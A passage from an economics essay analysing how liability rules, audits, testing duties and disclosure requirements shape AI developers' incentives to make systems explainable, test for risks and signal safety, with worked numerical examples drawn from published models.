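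*C*(*x*) + Ψ(*x*, *p*) + (1 − *p*)*m*η(*x*)*F*

The first term is the cost of making the system more or less explainable than its base level, *x*₀, which the firm would keep if nobody were checking. Either change costs money, because a more explainable system may be less accurate and a deliberately obscure one takes work to build.

The second term is the cost of complying, mainly through the firm's own audits. It rises increasingly fast as *p* approaches certainty. Explainability lowers both this cost and the cost of each further step towards compliance, because the firm's staff can see what their algorithm is doing.

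The last term is the expected fine. Misconduct occurs with probability 1 − *p*, the inspector audits with probability *m*, the audit detects the misconduct with probability η(*x*), and the firm then pays *F*. Lambin and Raizonville call explainability a "double-edged sword" because it makes compliance cheaper but may also raise η.

The inspector wants to prevent harm but finds audits expensive. He chooses *m* to minimise

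(1 − *m*η(*x*))(1 − *p*)*K* + γ(*m*)

Here γ(*m*) is the cost of auditing, which also rises at an increasing rate. Audits take place before the firm deploys the algorithm widely, so society suffers the harm only if misconduct occurs and no audit finds it.

The firm chooses its explainability first, in private. It then chooses how much to comply while the inspector chooses how often to audit, and each correctly anticipates the other. The inspector cannot see *x* beforehand, so he audits all firms equally often. (If firms had to disclose *x* before an audit, explainability would also become a signal.) In equilibrium, three conditions hold:

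*C*′(*x*) = −Ψₓ − η′(*x*)(1 − *p*)*mF*

Ψₚ = *m*η(*x*)*F*

γ′(*m*) = (1 − *p*)η(*x*)*K*

Ψₓ and Ψₚ are the rates at which the cost of complying changes as explainability and compliance rise, respectively. Under the second condition, the firm raises compliance until a little more would cost as much as it would save in expected fines. Under the third, the inspector adds audits until one more would cost as much as the harm it would prevent. The inspector gains little from auditing a firm that almost always complies, but without audits the firm has no reason to comply.

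The first condition determines how much explainability the firm chooses. Its right-hand side is what the firm saves on compliance from a little more explainability, minus the extra fines it expects because audits find more. The firm chooses more than *x*₀ if the saving is larger, and less if the extra fines are larger.

### When firms invest, hide or do nothing

Lambin and Raizonville's first proposition combines the first two conditions. The firm invests in explainability if and only if

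(1 − *p*) × (η′/η) × (Ψₚ/−Ψₓ) < 1

and obfuscates if the left-hand side is greater than 1. The factor η′/η is the proportional rise in detection when the system becomes a little more explainable. The last factor is large when compliance is expensive and explainability does little to make it cheaper. A firm that often breaks the rules, finds compliance costly and would be much easier to catch if it were more explainable has the strongest reason to hide.

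They also try specific cost functions, with *C* = *x*²/2, Ψ = *p*²/(*a* + *x*) and γ = *m*²/2, where *a* is a positive constant and the base level of explainability is 0. The firm then invests if η³*KF* is greater than 4η′. In one of their illustrations *K* is 1 and *F* is 4, so the firm invests if η³ is greater than η′. If an audit would catch 70% of misconduct in the unaltered system, the firm invests even if full explainability, *x* = 1, would let the inspector catch everything. If an audit would catch 50%, the firm invests only if full explainability would add less than 12.5 percentage points. At 20%, the limit is less than one point. A firm has less reason to invest in explainability when the inspector is weak, because it complies little when detection is unlikely and so gains little from making compliance cheaper.

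The size of the fine matters in a similar way. Lambin and Raizonville draw on Malik's 1990 work on law enforcement, which found that larger penalties lead offenders to spend more on avoiding detection. Under their cost functions, a large enough fine has the opposite effect, because it makes the firm want to comply and therefore to understand its own algorithm. With no fine, the firm has no reason to hide anything, so a small fine can be worse for explainability than either a large one or none.

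The next table uses their cost functions and their values *K* = 1 and *F* = 4. The other values are not theirs: *a* is 1, an audit of the unaltered system catches 50% of misconduct, and full explainability would raise that rate by 40 percentage points. The cost to society includes the firm's costs, the inspector's costs and the harm that is not prevented.

| Policy | Explainability *x* | Detection rate of an audit | Compliance | Audit frequency | Cost to society |
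|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No audits | 0 | 50% | 0% | 0% | 1.00 |
| Audits, firm free to obfuscate | −0.38 | 35% | 13% | 30% | 0.92 |
| Audits, *x* must be at least 0 | 0 | 50% | 33% | 33% | 0.72 |
| Audits, *x* must be at least 0.25 | 0.25 | 60% | 47% | 32% | 0.69 |

Lambin and Raizonville conclude that when firms respond by obfuscating, audits are counterproductive and governments should consider leaving firms alone or setting a minimum standard of explainability. The table supports the minimum standard but not leaving firms alone. Obfuscation wastes money and cuts compliance from 33% to 13%, but an inspector who finds only a third of misconduct still gets some compliance, and society is slightly better off than with no audits. Lambin and Raizonville acknowledge that comparisons of total welfare depend on the functions one assumes. With other numbers, society could be better off without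 audits, but the fact that firms obfuscate doesn't prove this.

Their second proposition covers the case where an audit can't find any misconduct in the unaltered system. The inspector then has no reason to audit, so the firm has no fine to fear. It doesn't comply or pay for explainability, and it has no need to hide its misconduct. They think this explains why so many machine-learning systems are black boxes over which regulators have little power. It also means that an opaque system is not in itself evidence of an intention to deceive.

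In the third proposition, firms that would be much easier to catch if they were more explainable invest nothing voluntarily, and if the law sets a minimum, they do exactly that much. A minimum standard requires someone to define and measure explainability. Lambin and Raizonville suggest audits that test what causes an algorithm's decisions, or technical analysis of the code, which they admit is very demanding.

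The firm and society value explainability differently because making misconduct easier to detect raises the firm's expected fines but prevents harm to society. The term η′(1 − *p*)*m* is multiplied by *F* and subtracted in the firm's calculation, but multiplied by *K* and added in society's. Lambin and Raizonville show that firms choose too little explainability if it helps inspectors at all and compliance is no higher than it should be.

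In another variant, the firm's own auditors and the inspector understand the algorithm equally often. The firm then invests in explainability only if it would comply more than half the time. The paper states this threshold as two-thirds, but its formulas give one half. If that is roughly right, the firms that choose to be explainable are mostly those that were already more likely to comply.

### From fines to damages

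Applying this to liability takes substitutions that Lambin and Raizonville do not make. Damages replace the fine, the chance that a harmed person sues replaces the chance of an audit, and the chance that she proves her claim replaces η(*x*). The last two together make up the recovery probability, the chance that a harmed person can prove the claim and collect. The analogy is loose because an audit in their model prevents the harm, while a lawsuit only moves money afterwards. People also sue because they expect to win, whereas the inspector audits to protect society.

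In the running example, the developer faces strict liability for a possible $100 million harm. If its system is opaque, the recovery probability is 0.4. For an extra $0.3 million, the developer can make the system explainable, which raises the recovery probability to 0.8 and changes nothing else.

| Choice | Spending on safety and explainability | Expected harm | Cost to society | Expected damages | Developer's cost |
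|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opaque, careless | $0 | $4 million | $4 million | $1.6 million | $1.6 million |
| Opaque, careful | $1 million | $2 million | $3 million | $0.8 million | $1.8 million |
| Explainable, careless | $0.3 million | $4 million | $4.3 million | $3.2 million | $3.5 million |
| Explainable, careful | $1.3 million | $2 million | $3.3 million | $1.6 million | $2.9 million |

The developer stays opaque and careless, which costs it $1.6 million. Being explainable and careful would cost it $2.9 million, though it would reduce society's cost from $4 million to $3.3 million.

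As before, strict liability makes this developer careful only if the recovery probability *r* is above one half, because carelessness costs it $4*r* million and care costs it $(1 + 2*r*) million. The probability is above one half if the system is explainable and below one half if it is opaque, so strict liability would make the developer careful only if the developer first made its system explainable, which would help its own victims prove their claims. It has no reason to do so, because both costs rise with *r*. Even if explainability were free, the developer would reject it, since it would pay $2.6 million instead of $1.6 million. If the system had been explainable from the start, the developer would pay up to $1 million to make it opaque.

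In this example, explainability doesn't reduce risk and is useful only as evidence, so society would do best with an opaque system and a careful developer, at $3 million. But this developer isn't careful without that evidence.

Raising damages solves only part of the problem. If courts multiplied damages by 2.5, the opaque developer would be careful, but staying opaque would save it $2 million instead of $1 million. If it could use some of that saving to lower the recovery probability to 0.1, it would be careless again.

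Explainability also makes safety cheaper, and a large enough saving could persuade the developer to adopt it. In the basic model, interpretability tools cut the cost of the extreme choice, which leaves a 1% risk, from $4 million to $1.5 million. A strictly liable developer adopted them because every victim recovered damages. Here the tools would also raise the recovery probability to 0.8, so the developer would pay $0.3 million for explainability, $1.5 million for safety and $0.8 million in damages. The total of $2.6 million is more than the $1.6 million it pays without the tools, so it rejects them, even though they would reduce society's cost from $4 million to $2.8 million. The developer would adopt them only if the extreme choice cost less than $0.5 million.

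Under a negligence rule, evidence can also favour the developer. Lambin and Raizonville leave this out because they assume that the inspector never fines an innocent firm, but a court can blame a careful developer by mistake. Suppose the court finds careful developers negligent 30% of the time and careless ones 40%, and every harmed person sues. An opaque developer then expects a cost of $1.6 million whether it is careful or not. If $0.3 million of explainability let the court judge correctly, a careful developer would pay $1.3 million in all, so it would buy explainability and be careful. But the saving is small. If the court caught careless developers only 30% of the time, staying opaque and careless would cost $1.2 million, and the developer would do that instead. A presumption against developers that cannot explain their systems would increase the saving from explainability.

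### Choosing not to know

A developer also decides how much to find out about its own system. It can test for a particular danger or release the system without doing so. In *Liability and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk*, Shavell (1992) found that under strict liability, people who might cause harm obtain as much information about the risk as is best for society. The reasoning is the same as for care. A developer that pays for all the harm obtains information whenever it is worth the cost.

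Suppose one system in four has a hidden fault. A faulty system carries the risks of the running example, 4% if the developer is careless and 2% if the developer is careful, and a sound system carries none. A $100,000 test shows whether the developer's system is faulty.

Without the test, being careless costs society $1 million on average, a quarter of $4 million. Being careful with every system would cost $1.5 million, so a developer that doesn't know whether its system is faulty should be careless. With the test, it can be careful only when the system is faulty, which lowers the average cost to $850,000, including the test. Society is therefore better off if the developer runs the test.

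| Rule | Developer's cost without the test | Developer's cost with the test | Does it test? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability, every victim collects | $1 million | $0.85 million | Yes |
| Negligence, court asks only whether the developer was careful given what it knew | $0 | $0.35 million | No |
| Negligence, court also asks whether it should have tested | $1 million | $0.35 million | Yes |
| Strict liability, recovery probability 0.4 without the test and 0.8 after it finds a fault | $0.4 million | $0.75 million | No |
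| Negligence, court also asks about testing, recovery probability 0.4 without the test | $0.4 million | $0.35 million | Yes |

The first row shows Shavell's result. In the second, the developer is better off not knowing about the fault. Without that knowledge, it acts reasonably when it skips $1 million of care that would prevent only $0.5 million of harm on average, so it owes nothing. If it tests and finds the fault, it must spend the $1 million or be negligent. In the third row, the court treats the failure to test as negligence in itself, so the developer can no longer avoid liability by staying ignorant.

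In the fourth row, the test gives the other side evidence, because a report showing that the system can cause this kind of harm makes it easier for a victim to prove that it did. Strict liability then stops rewarding the developer for learning about a danger, because learning about it makes the developer more likely to have to pay damages.

### Testing creates evidence

Ramakrishnan expects AI developers to face the incentive in the fourth row. A company that finds and records a danger in its product may point to its diligence as proof of reasonable care. But the record also gives claimants' lawyers evidence that the product can cause the harm and that the company knew, which can expose it to punitive damages. A company that finds such evidence may have a reason not to examine it closely, disclose it or look for more. Liability adds to the reasons it would already have because of customers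 and the press.

The pattern is familiar from lawsuits over toxic substances, and Ramakrishnan cites earlier legal scholarship on why a chemical maker might rationally decide not to test. He thinks AI may be a worse case. Regulators can demand reports or testing from makers of chemicals, cars and consumer goods, and he sees no similar regime for AI. He notes that recent statutes in California and New York require frontier developers to adopt safety protocols, so the contrast is weaker than it was. Society also depends unusually heavily on AI companies to discover the risks of their own products, because they have the experts and private information. If liability discourages these companies from investigating, few others can do it for them.

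Ramakrishnan doesn't point to any measured drop in testing at AI companies. Some evidence points the other way. OpenAI relied on its test record when it answered the Raine suit, so at least one developer expects its testing to help in court. Under negligence, a developer benefits from tests it expects to pass, so his worry applies mainly to tests that might find something new and alarming.

One possible answer is to switch to strict liability, so that a claimant would not have to prove what the company knew. Ramakrishnan thinks this would help only partly, because evidence of bad conduct would still raise awards for pain and suffering and could bring punitive damages. A legislature could abolish both, but he thinks the harm would outweigh the benefit, because damages that only compensate victims can leave companies with too little reason to take care.

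He also argues that strict liability may make the problem worse. When the claimant doesn't have to prove carelessness, the case depends on whether the system caused the harm, so evidence of causation becomes more dangerous to the developer. His example is a developer deciding whether to release a model's weights (the numerical settings that make it work) so that anyone can download and run it. The developer could instead keep the model on its own computers and log the requests users send. If a criminal uses a downloaded copy for a cyberattack, the victims will find it hard to prove which model the criminal used. The developer therefore has a reason to release the weights, which Ramakrishnan considers riskier, because downloaded copies are harder to trace.

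In the running example, suppose a developer has already done its $1 million of testing and can either keep the model on its own computers or release the weights. Keeping the model carries a 2% risk and a recovery probability of 0.8, while releasing the weights carries a 4% risk and a recovery probability of 0.2. Under strict liability, the developer expects to pay $1.6 million in damages if it keeps the model and $0.8 million if it releases the weights, so it releases them. Under negligence, it owes nothing if it keeps the model and the court assesses its care correctly. If the court considers the open release careless, the developer expects to pay $0.8 million for it, so it keeps the model. The court would first have to decide whether the benefits of open release justified the extra risk, which is hard.

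A strictly liable developer still pays more when the risk rises, so Ramakrishnan goes slightly too far in saying that no countervailing incentive operates under strict liability. The developer gains from the untraceable release only if the recovery probability falls by a larger factor than the risk rises. If the recovery probability had only halved, to 0.4, while the risk doubled, the two releases would have cost the developer the same.

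He doesn't claim that negligence is better in every respect. As the second row of the testing table shows, it can be worse because a developer that doesn't know about a danger may have no duty to guard against it. Whether negligence is better depends on whether a court is more likely to punish a developer for not having looked or to reject a claim for lack of proof that the system caused the harm. For models that anyone can download and run, lack of proof seems the larger problem.

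### Making ignorance expensive

The second and third rows of the testing table suggest that courts should treat a failure to test as carelessness. Under negligence, a claimant can already argue that a reasonable developer would have run more tests. But she must also prove that the missing test would have prevented her injury, which is difficult when nobody knows what it would have found. Ramakrishnan points out that courts often relax this requirement. In *Zuchowicz*, a US appeals court held that if an act is negligent because it raises the chance of a certain kind of accident, and that kind of accident happens, a jury may infer that the negligence caused it. Without this inference, a developer would benefit from keeping no records.

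Ramakrishnan also suggests changes that would need legislation. A developer that loses a lawsuit would pay extra damages if it had not discovered and disclosed the harm, or had not taken reasonable steps to do so. It would also pay extra if it had not hired competent, independent outsiders to look regularly for risks of that kind. After a catastrophe, directors and officers could be personally liable if the company had not hired such investigators. He would also consider penalties for a developer that caused a catastrophe after failing to take a concrete precaution that a comparable company was taking.

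In the fourth row of the table, the untested developer expects to pay $0.4 million and the tested one $0.75 million. Multiplying damages by a little under 1.9 for developers that had not tested would make the two costs equal, and any larger multiple would make testing cheaper. But the penalty applies only when a victim wins. If only one victim in ten could collect without the test, the multiple would have to be 7.5. The penalty is therefore weakest where not testing helps the developer most.

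Ramakrishnan doubts that any of these changes would be enough, partly because a developer already bankrupted by the harm has little to fear from a penalty. He concludes that the law must require frontier developers to investigate and reduce their risks before harm occurs, and that outsiders, whether officials or private firms, must have the power to check that they do. He used to think such regulation might be premature, but changed his mind because he now sees highly dangerous capabilities emerging.

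In the testing example, a duty to test works well together with liability. A developer that must test has to reveal the fault, and this evidence, which deterred it from testing voluntarily, raises the recovery probability to 0.8. At that level, being careful is the cheaper choice, so the developer spends the $1 million when the system is faulty, and society's average cost falls from $1 million to $0.85 million. With the duty but no liability, the developer would learn of the fault and have no financial reason to act on it.

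The example assumes the test is good. A developer that must test but would rather not find anything can choose an easy test, or report the results in a form from which an inspector can learn little. A duty to test therefore has to specify what the inspector sees.

### An inspector who can see only part of the system

Blattner, Nelson and Spiess (2021), in *Unpacking the Black Box*, study what an overseer should ask to see when it can't examine the whole system. The overseer, or principal, might be a financial regulator, and the agent a lender that builds an algorithm to predict which borrowers will repay. The lender might take more risk than the regulator would like, or it might not care whether its scores lead it to reject more minority applicants. The algorithm has too many parameters for the regulator to examine in full, or the lender may want to keep it secret, so the regulator sees only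 an "explanation", a simple linear summary of how the algorithm uses a few chosen variables.

The regulator could require a model simple enough to read in full. This removes the conflict, because the lender can no longer hide anything, but it gives up the accuracy of the complex model. Or the regulator could allow any model whose explanation looks acceptable. Blattner and colleagues prove that full transparency can be best only if the regulator's ideal model is easier to describe in simple terms than the difference between what the regulator and the lender want. A good credit score may depend on hundreds of variables in complicated ways, while the regulator and the lender may disagree about only a few of them. In that case, the regulator does better to allow the complex model and check those few variables.

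They also compare two kinds of explanation. An agnostic explanation gives the best summary of the model's average behaviour, which is what many existing tools aim for. A targeted explanation focuses on the variables most closely connected with the conflict. Agnostic explanations are generally inefficient, because a summary of average behaviour can leave out what the lender has a motive to get wrong.

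They tested this on US credit bureau data, training a complex model on over 200,000 borrowers and more than 500 variables. They then worked out which model a lender would choose under each rule and how it would perform on borrowers outside the training data. A lender free to choose any model was 4.5 percentage points more likely to approve non-minority applicants than minority ones. Requiring a simple, transparent model reduced this gap only to 3.5 points and made predictions considerably worse. Checking a complex model with an agnostic explanation reduced the gap to 0.9 points, and a targeted explanation brought it close to zero while prediction remained good. In a second test, a regulator worried about loans going bad in a recession also did better with a complex model and a targeted explanation. Both the lender and the regulator preferred the complex, checked models to the simple one.

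The data are real, but the lenders and regulators are simulated, so these results show what a profit-maximising lender would do under each rule, not what any bank did. Blattner and colleagues also assume that the explanation is accurate. Their lender can tailor its model to the rule but can't distort the summary, whereas Lambin and Raizonville's firm can make its whole system harder to read. A developer with a strong motive to hide might do both. Blattner and colleagues also cite computer scientists who have found that simple explanations can miss important behaviour.

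The same reasoning could apply to a duty to test AI systems for safety, though Blattner and colleagues do not discuss one. A developer already has commercial reasons to make its system accurate and useful on average, so an inspector learns little from reports of average performance about where the developer's interests differ from society's. They differ most over harm to people who aren't its customers, especially harm that would be hard to trace back to it. A test closer to a targeted explanation would check whether the system would help a criminal break into a stranger's bank account, and the results would be kept for anyone later harmed. The developer would least want to run tests like this, because they produce evidence that raises its expected damages.

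A targeted explanation works only if the inspector knows in advance where the conflict is. The credit regulator knows it is worried about minority applicants or a recession. For a general-purpose AI model, the most serious harm may be one nobody has thought to test for, so an inspector who can see only part of the system would have to guess which part matters.

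## Explainability as a signal of a careful developer

An inspector who must guess where a developer's faults lie would have an easier job if careful developers could identify themselves. Careful developers have reason to try, since customers would pay them more, insurers would charge them less, and inspectors might leave them alone. But as with Shavell's restaurants, they need a signal that careless developers would not find worth copying.

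The economist Michael Spence worked out this logic in 1973, using the example of job applicants. An employer cannot see how productive an applicant will be but can see whether he has a degree. If studying is harder for less productive people, some wage premiums will make a degree worthwhile for the productive applicants but not for the others. The employer can then identify the productive applicants by their degrees, even if they learned nothing useful from them. If a degree were equally hard for everyone, the employer would learn nothing from it, however hard it was, because either all applicants would find it worth getting or none would.

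### When documentation separates developers

Suppose some AI developers are careful and others careless, and outsiders can't tell them apart. Any developer can document its system well enough for outsiders to follow why it produced a given output. This costs a careful developer $0.3 million and a careless one $1.5 million. Developers that provide this documentation receive a reward, such as a higher price.

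| Reward | Careful developer's gain from documenting | Careless developer's gain from documenting | Who documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.2 million | −$0.1 million | −$1.3 million | Nobody |
| $1 million | $0.7 million | −$0.5 million | Careful developers only |
| $2 million | $1.7 million | $0.5 million | Everybody |

With a reward between $0.3 million and $1.5 million, such as $1 million, careful and careless developers act differently, which economists call a separating equilibrium. With a smaller or larger reward, both kinds of developer act alike, which is called a pooling equilibrium, and outsiders learn nothing from their behavior.

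The $2 million reward can last only if somebody pays it whether or not the developer is careful, as a government would if it gave a tax credit to every developer that filed the documents. Customers would not keep paying it. Suppose that they would pay $2 million more for a system from a developer they knew to be careful than for one from a developer they knew to be careless, that half of all developers are careful, and that documentation costs a careless developer $1.5 million. If every developer documented, customers would pay only $1 million extra for a documented system, and careless developers would lose money by documenting. If only careful developers documented, customers would pay the full $2 million extra, and a careless developer would gain by starting. In equilibrium, every careful developer and a third of careless developers document their systems. Three-quarters of documented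 systems then come from careful developers, so customers pay $1.5 million extra, which equals a careless developer's cost of documentation.

A careful developer can avoid this by documenting more. If costs rise in proportion, a third more documentation would cost it $0.4 million and a careless developer $2 million, so imitation would no longer be profitable. The careful developer would be left with $1.6 million instead of $1.2 million. It would spend the extra $0.1 million only to discourage imitators, whether or not anyone read the added pages.

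### When the developer also chooses how careful to be

Spence's applicants could not change how productive they were, but a developer decides how careful to be. In the running example, care costs $1 million, so a careful, documented system costs $1.3 million and a careless, documented one $1.5 million. If there is no liability, any reward for documentation above $1.3 million, however large, makes the developer careful. A law requiring the documentation would have the same effect without a reward, because complying would cost less with care than without it.

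A reward for documentation makes a developer careful only if care saves more on documentation than it costs. Here care saves $1.2 million and costs $1 million. If a careless developer could document its system for $0.9 million, no reward would make it careful, because it would document the system and collect the reward without taking more care.

Liability can reduce the required reward. Under strict liability with a recovery probability of 0.4, the careless choice costs the developer $1.6 million and the careful one $1.8 million. If documentation didn't help victims recover damages, a reward above $0.5 million would be enough to make the developer careful and documented. But documentation that convinces customers will often help victims too. If it raises the recovery probability to 0.8, the careful and documented choice costs $2.9 million before the reward, and the reward must again exceed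 $1.3 million.

The extra damages do help by making the signal harder to imitate. Documentation makes a developer easier to sue, which adds $0.8 million to a careful developer's expected damages and $1.6 million to a careless one's, because the careless one causes twice as much harm. Including the cost of writing it, documentation now costs the careful developer $1.1 million and the careless one $3.1 million.

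### Why the costs might differ, and what happens if they don't

A careful developer has usually already run the tests and kept the results, so it only has to organise them. A careless developer must run the tests for the first time or invent the results, and invented results have to agree with one another and with what an outsider finds when rerunning the system. Honest documentation of a carelessly built system would also reveal faults that the developer would have to fix or explain away.

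Documentation costs can differ for reasons unrelated to care. A simple system is easier to document than a complex one, and a large company with a compliance department can probably document its system more cheaply than a start-up can. If these differences are larger than the difference that care makes, customers can infer from documentation only that the developer is large or its system is simple.

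The greater danger is that every developer will be able to produce convincing explanations cheaply. Language models can write fluent technical prose about almost anything, and an explanation can persuade a reader without describing what the system did. If documentation costs both kinds of developer $0.3 million, no reward will lead only the careful one to document. Liability can restore some of the difference in cost, but only if the documents actually help victims. In that case, with the extra damages included, documenting costs the careful developer $1.1 million and the careless one $1.9 million, so a reward between those amounts would still lead only the careful one to document.

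If the careless developer's documents are persuasive but useless as evidence, they add nothing to its damages and cost it only $0.3 million. Documenting still costs the honest developer $1.1 million. If the reward is $0.7 million, only the careless developer would document. Customers who understood this would treat a well-explained system as a warning, and the reward would disappear.

In *Everybody Out of the Pool*, a model of competing firms under product liability, firms may make claims about safety or stay silent. In equilibrium, their claims give customers no information beyond what they can infer from the price. Explanations that are easy to fake would probably be no more informative. A check that a careless developer would fail, such as a rerun of the tests by an independent laboratory, can keep documentation informative.

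### An inspector who sees explainability before auditing

In the audit game of the previous section, the inspector can't see how explainable a system is before he audits it. Lambin and Raizonville also study what happens if firms must disclose this first. The firm now chooses its explainability *x* knowing that the inspector will see it and adjust his audit frequency *m*. Its condition for the best *x* becomes

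*C*′(*x*) = −Ψₓ − (1 − *p*)*F*(η′(*x*)*m* + η(*x*)*m*′(*x*))

The new term is *m*′(*x*), the rate at which audits become more frequent as explainability rises. If it is negative, the inspector audits explainable firms less, and disclosure gives firms a further reason to be explainable. If it is positive, he audits them more, and disclosure puts them off. It has the same sign as

Ψₓₚη + η′[(1 − *p*)Ψₚₚ − *m*η*F*]

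Ψₓₚ, which is negative, measures how explainability changes the cost of each further step towards compliance. Ψₚₚ measures how quickly that cost rises as compliance increases.

The term Ψₓₚη is the commitment effect. An explainable firm can comply more cheaply, so the inspector expects it to comply more and audits it less. Lambin and Raizonville describe this as signalling compliance, but it works differently from the degree in Spence's model. Explainability shows that a firm has given itself a reason to comply. It doesn't reveal which firms were careful to begin with, because all the firms in the model are alike.

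The rest of the expression is the opportunism effect. An audit is more likely to find misconduct at an explainable firm, so the inspector has a reason to audit such firms more often. The part with (1 − *p*)Ψₚₚ represents this incentive. The part with *m*η*F* works against it, because accurate audits make frequent ones less necessary.

Proposition 4 covers the case where explainability doesn't help the inspector (η′ = 0). Only the commitment effect remains, and disclosure always increases both explainability and compliance. Under Proposition 5, disclosure reduces both when the fine is small and explainability makes audits much more effective but does little to make compliance cheaper.

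Their specific cost functions give a sharper test. If the firm complies more than half the time, the commitment effect always dominates. If it complies less than half the time, the commitment effect dominates only when

η′ < (η³*KF*/4) × (1 − *p*)/(½ − *p*)

Without disclosure, the firm invests in explainability only if η′ is below η³*KF*/4. Disclosure multiplies that threshold by a factor that is always greater than 2, so it backfires only with firms that would have obfuscated anyway, and it reduces obfuscation by those that would have obfuscated only mildly.

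The next table uses the same values as the audit table in the previous section, including the 50% chance that an audit of the unaltered system finds misconduct. In the first two rows, that chance stays at 50% whatever the firm does. In the last two rows, full explainability would raise it by 40 percentage points.

| Does explainability help the inspector? | Does he see it before auditing? | Explainability *x* | Compliance | Audit frequency | Cost to society |
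|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 0.10 | 36% | 32% | 0.71 |
| No | Yes | 0.22 | 38% | 31% | 0.71 |
| Yes | No | −0.38 | 13% | 30% | 0.92 |
| Yes | Yes | −0.65 | 4% | 23% | 1.15 |

When explainability doesn't help the inspector, disclosure doubles the firm's investment but barely benefits society, because compliance rises only slightly and the firm invests partly to be audited less. When explainability does help the inspector, disclosure makes the firm hide much more, and society's cost is 1.15, compared with 1.00 if there were no audits. With these numbers, Lambin and Raizonville's advice to consider leaving firms alone is correct, although the table in the previous section did not support it.

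They suggest that the legislature could instruct the inspector to ignore an audit's expected success in his decisions. He would have to keep to this even after a firm had opened its system to him and auditing that firm would be the best use of his time. If he can't, they recommend that firms not disclose their explainability beforehand.

Lambin and Raizonville don't discuss lawsuits, but opportunism would probably be stronger in them. Lawyers who are paid only if they win look for cases they can prove, and no legislature can tell them to ignore the strength of the evidence. The commitment effect would be weaker, at least under strict liability, where care makes accidents rarer but doesn't discourage a victim from suing after one. Under negligence, a lawyer who believes the developer was careful has less reason to take the case.

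### How liability changes what a price reveals

Customers can also judge safety from the price. In *Product Safety*, Daughety and Reinganum (1992, published 1995) worked out how this depends on who pays for accidents. In their model, a monopolist develops a product, learns how likely it is to injure a user, and sets a price. Customers can't see the risk but can draw conclusions about it from the price. Safer products cost more to make, and the law splits the loss from an injury between the firm and the customer.

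A safe firm has to choose a price that an unsafe firm would not want to copy. That price depends on which firm has the higher cost per customer, counting both production and expected damages. If firms pay little after an accident, the safe product costs more to supply, so the safe firm charges a high price. This drives away some customers, but losing them would hurt an unsafe firm more because it makes a bigger profit on each one. If firms pay most of the loss, the unsafe product costs more to supply, so the safe firm charges a low price and sells a lot. An unsafe firm could not afford to do the same because of the claims that would follow.

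*Products Liability, Signaling and Disclosure* (Daughety and Reinganum, 2008) presents a two-type version of this model. Its formulas can describe an invented AI service that fails 2% of its customers if it is safe and 4% if it is not. Each failure causes $2,000 of harm, and the safe version costs $20 more per customer to run. The number of customers, in thousands, is 300 minus the price minus the harm each customer expects to bear.

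| Who bears the harm | Safe developer's price if customers could see safety | Price that reveals safety | Safe developer's profit at that price | Unsafe developer's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customers bear all of it | $140 | $199 | $10.9 million | $12.1 million |
| Developer pays 75% | $170 | $141 | $13.6 million | $12.1 million |

Liability reverses the direction of the price signal and makes safety more profitable. When customers bear the harm, the safe developer has to raise its price so much to signal safety that it earns less than the unsafe one, so a developer would rather have an unsafe product. If the developer pays for 75% of the harm, the safe one earns more. If it pays for exactly half, the two versions cost the same to supply, and the price can't reveal which is safe.

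The 1995 model adds the firm's research. When liability is high enough for a low price to signal safety, the firm stops looking for a safer design sooner than it would if customers could see the risk, so its products are less safe on average. When liability is low, it may even do research to make its product less safe and cheaper. A firm facing high liability would like the government to set a minimum safety standard before the firm starts its research. If customers know that very dangerous products can't be sold, a safe firm doesn't have to cut its price as far to distinguish itself.

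These results apply to harm that customers suffer. Customers have little reason to pay more for a system that is safer for strangers, such as the owner of the hacked bank account, so any reward for protecting strangers has to come from inspectors, insurers, courts or customers who might themselves be liable.

### Proving safety instead of signalling it

A developer may be able to prove its safety directly, for instance by paying an independent laboratory to test the system. In the 2008 paper, a firm can pay a fixed cost to do this. An unsafe firm never does, since customers will recognise it anyway. In the example where customers bear all the harm, the safe developer pays for proof if it costs less than $3.5 million, the profit it would otherwise lose by charging $199 instead of $140. Customers would also gain from the lower price, and society as a whole would gain up to $8.9 million. If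 the proof costs between $3.5 million and $8.9 million, the developer does not buy it even though society would benefit.

A law that requires proof from every developer can correct this, but it also makes unsafe developers pay for proof that nobody needs. If half of developers are safe, the law is worthwhile when proof costs between $3.5 million and about $4.4 million. Daughety and Reinganum point out that the law also gives developers a reason to make safer products, because a safe developer that has to prove its safety earns more than an unsafe one.

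When the developer pays for 75% of the harm, proving safety makes things worse even if the proof is free. A developer that has proved its safety no longer needs a low price to signal it, so it raises the price from $141 to $170 and sells less. A law requiring disclosure is therefore most useful where liability is weak. Daughety and Reinganum also find that safe firms have less reason to prove their safety if a few customers believe every product is safe, and more reason if a few believe the worst.

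### Why silence is not always bad news

If developers can prove their systems' expected harm for free, one might expect all of them to do so. Suppose a third of systems have each of the expected harms in the running example, $1 million, $2 million and $4 million. Customers bear the harm, so they reduce what they will pay for a system by the harm they expect. If every developer were silent, customers would expect a harm of $2.33 million. Developers at $1 million and $2 million would then gain by proving their figures. Only those at $4 million would stay silent, and customers would infer that figure from their silence. The economist Sanford Grossman published a version of this argument in 1981, and economists call the process unravelling.

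Voluntary disclosure is incomplete if proof is expensive, or if some developers don't know their own risk. Polinsky and Shavell (2010) model the second case in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*. Suppose half of the developers have not tested their systems, and customers can't distinguish them from developers that are hiding a known risk. There are three untested developers for each one that is hiding, so customers expect $2.75 million of harm from a silent developer. Developers with an expected harm of $4 million are each $1.25 million better off than they would be if customers knew the truth. Untested developers are each about $0.42 million worse off than they would be if customers knew they were untested.

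Forcing developers to disclose whatever they know would stop them from hiding bad results, but it would also reduce testing. Under voluntary disclosure, a developer that tests can announce a good result and keep quiet about a bad one, which makes a test worth about $0.83 million to the developer in the example. Under mandatory disclosure, the developer's price would rise after good results and fall after bad ones, and these changes would cancel out on average, so the test would be worth nothing. In Polinsky and Shavell's own model, a test is still worth something under mandatory disclosure because a firm that knows its risk can set a better price, but it is always worth less than under voluntary disclosure.

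They conclude that either rule can be better for society. Mandatory disclosure gives customers everything developers know, but voluntary disclosure leads developers to find out more and announce some of the extra good news. They could not find a simple condition for when each rule is better. Ideally, the government would also require the right amount of testing, but regulators rarely know what that is. For example, US rules require bicycle makers to test brakes for a 150-pound rider but not for a heavier one.

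Polinsky and Shavell then add liability. These conclusions still hold under negligence, because careful developers owe nothing and customers therefore still want to know how large the remaining harm is. Under strict liability, the choice between the two disclosure rules doesn't matter. Customers recover all their losses, so they don't care about the risk, and developers gain nothing by announcing or hiding it. The information still affects what customers buy, because a developer that finds a danger expects to pay more damages and raises its price.

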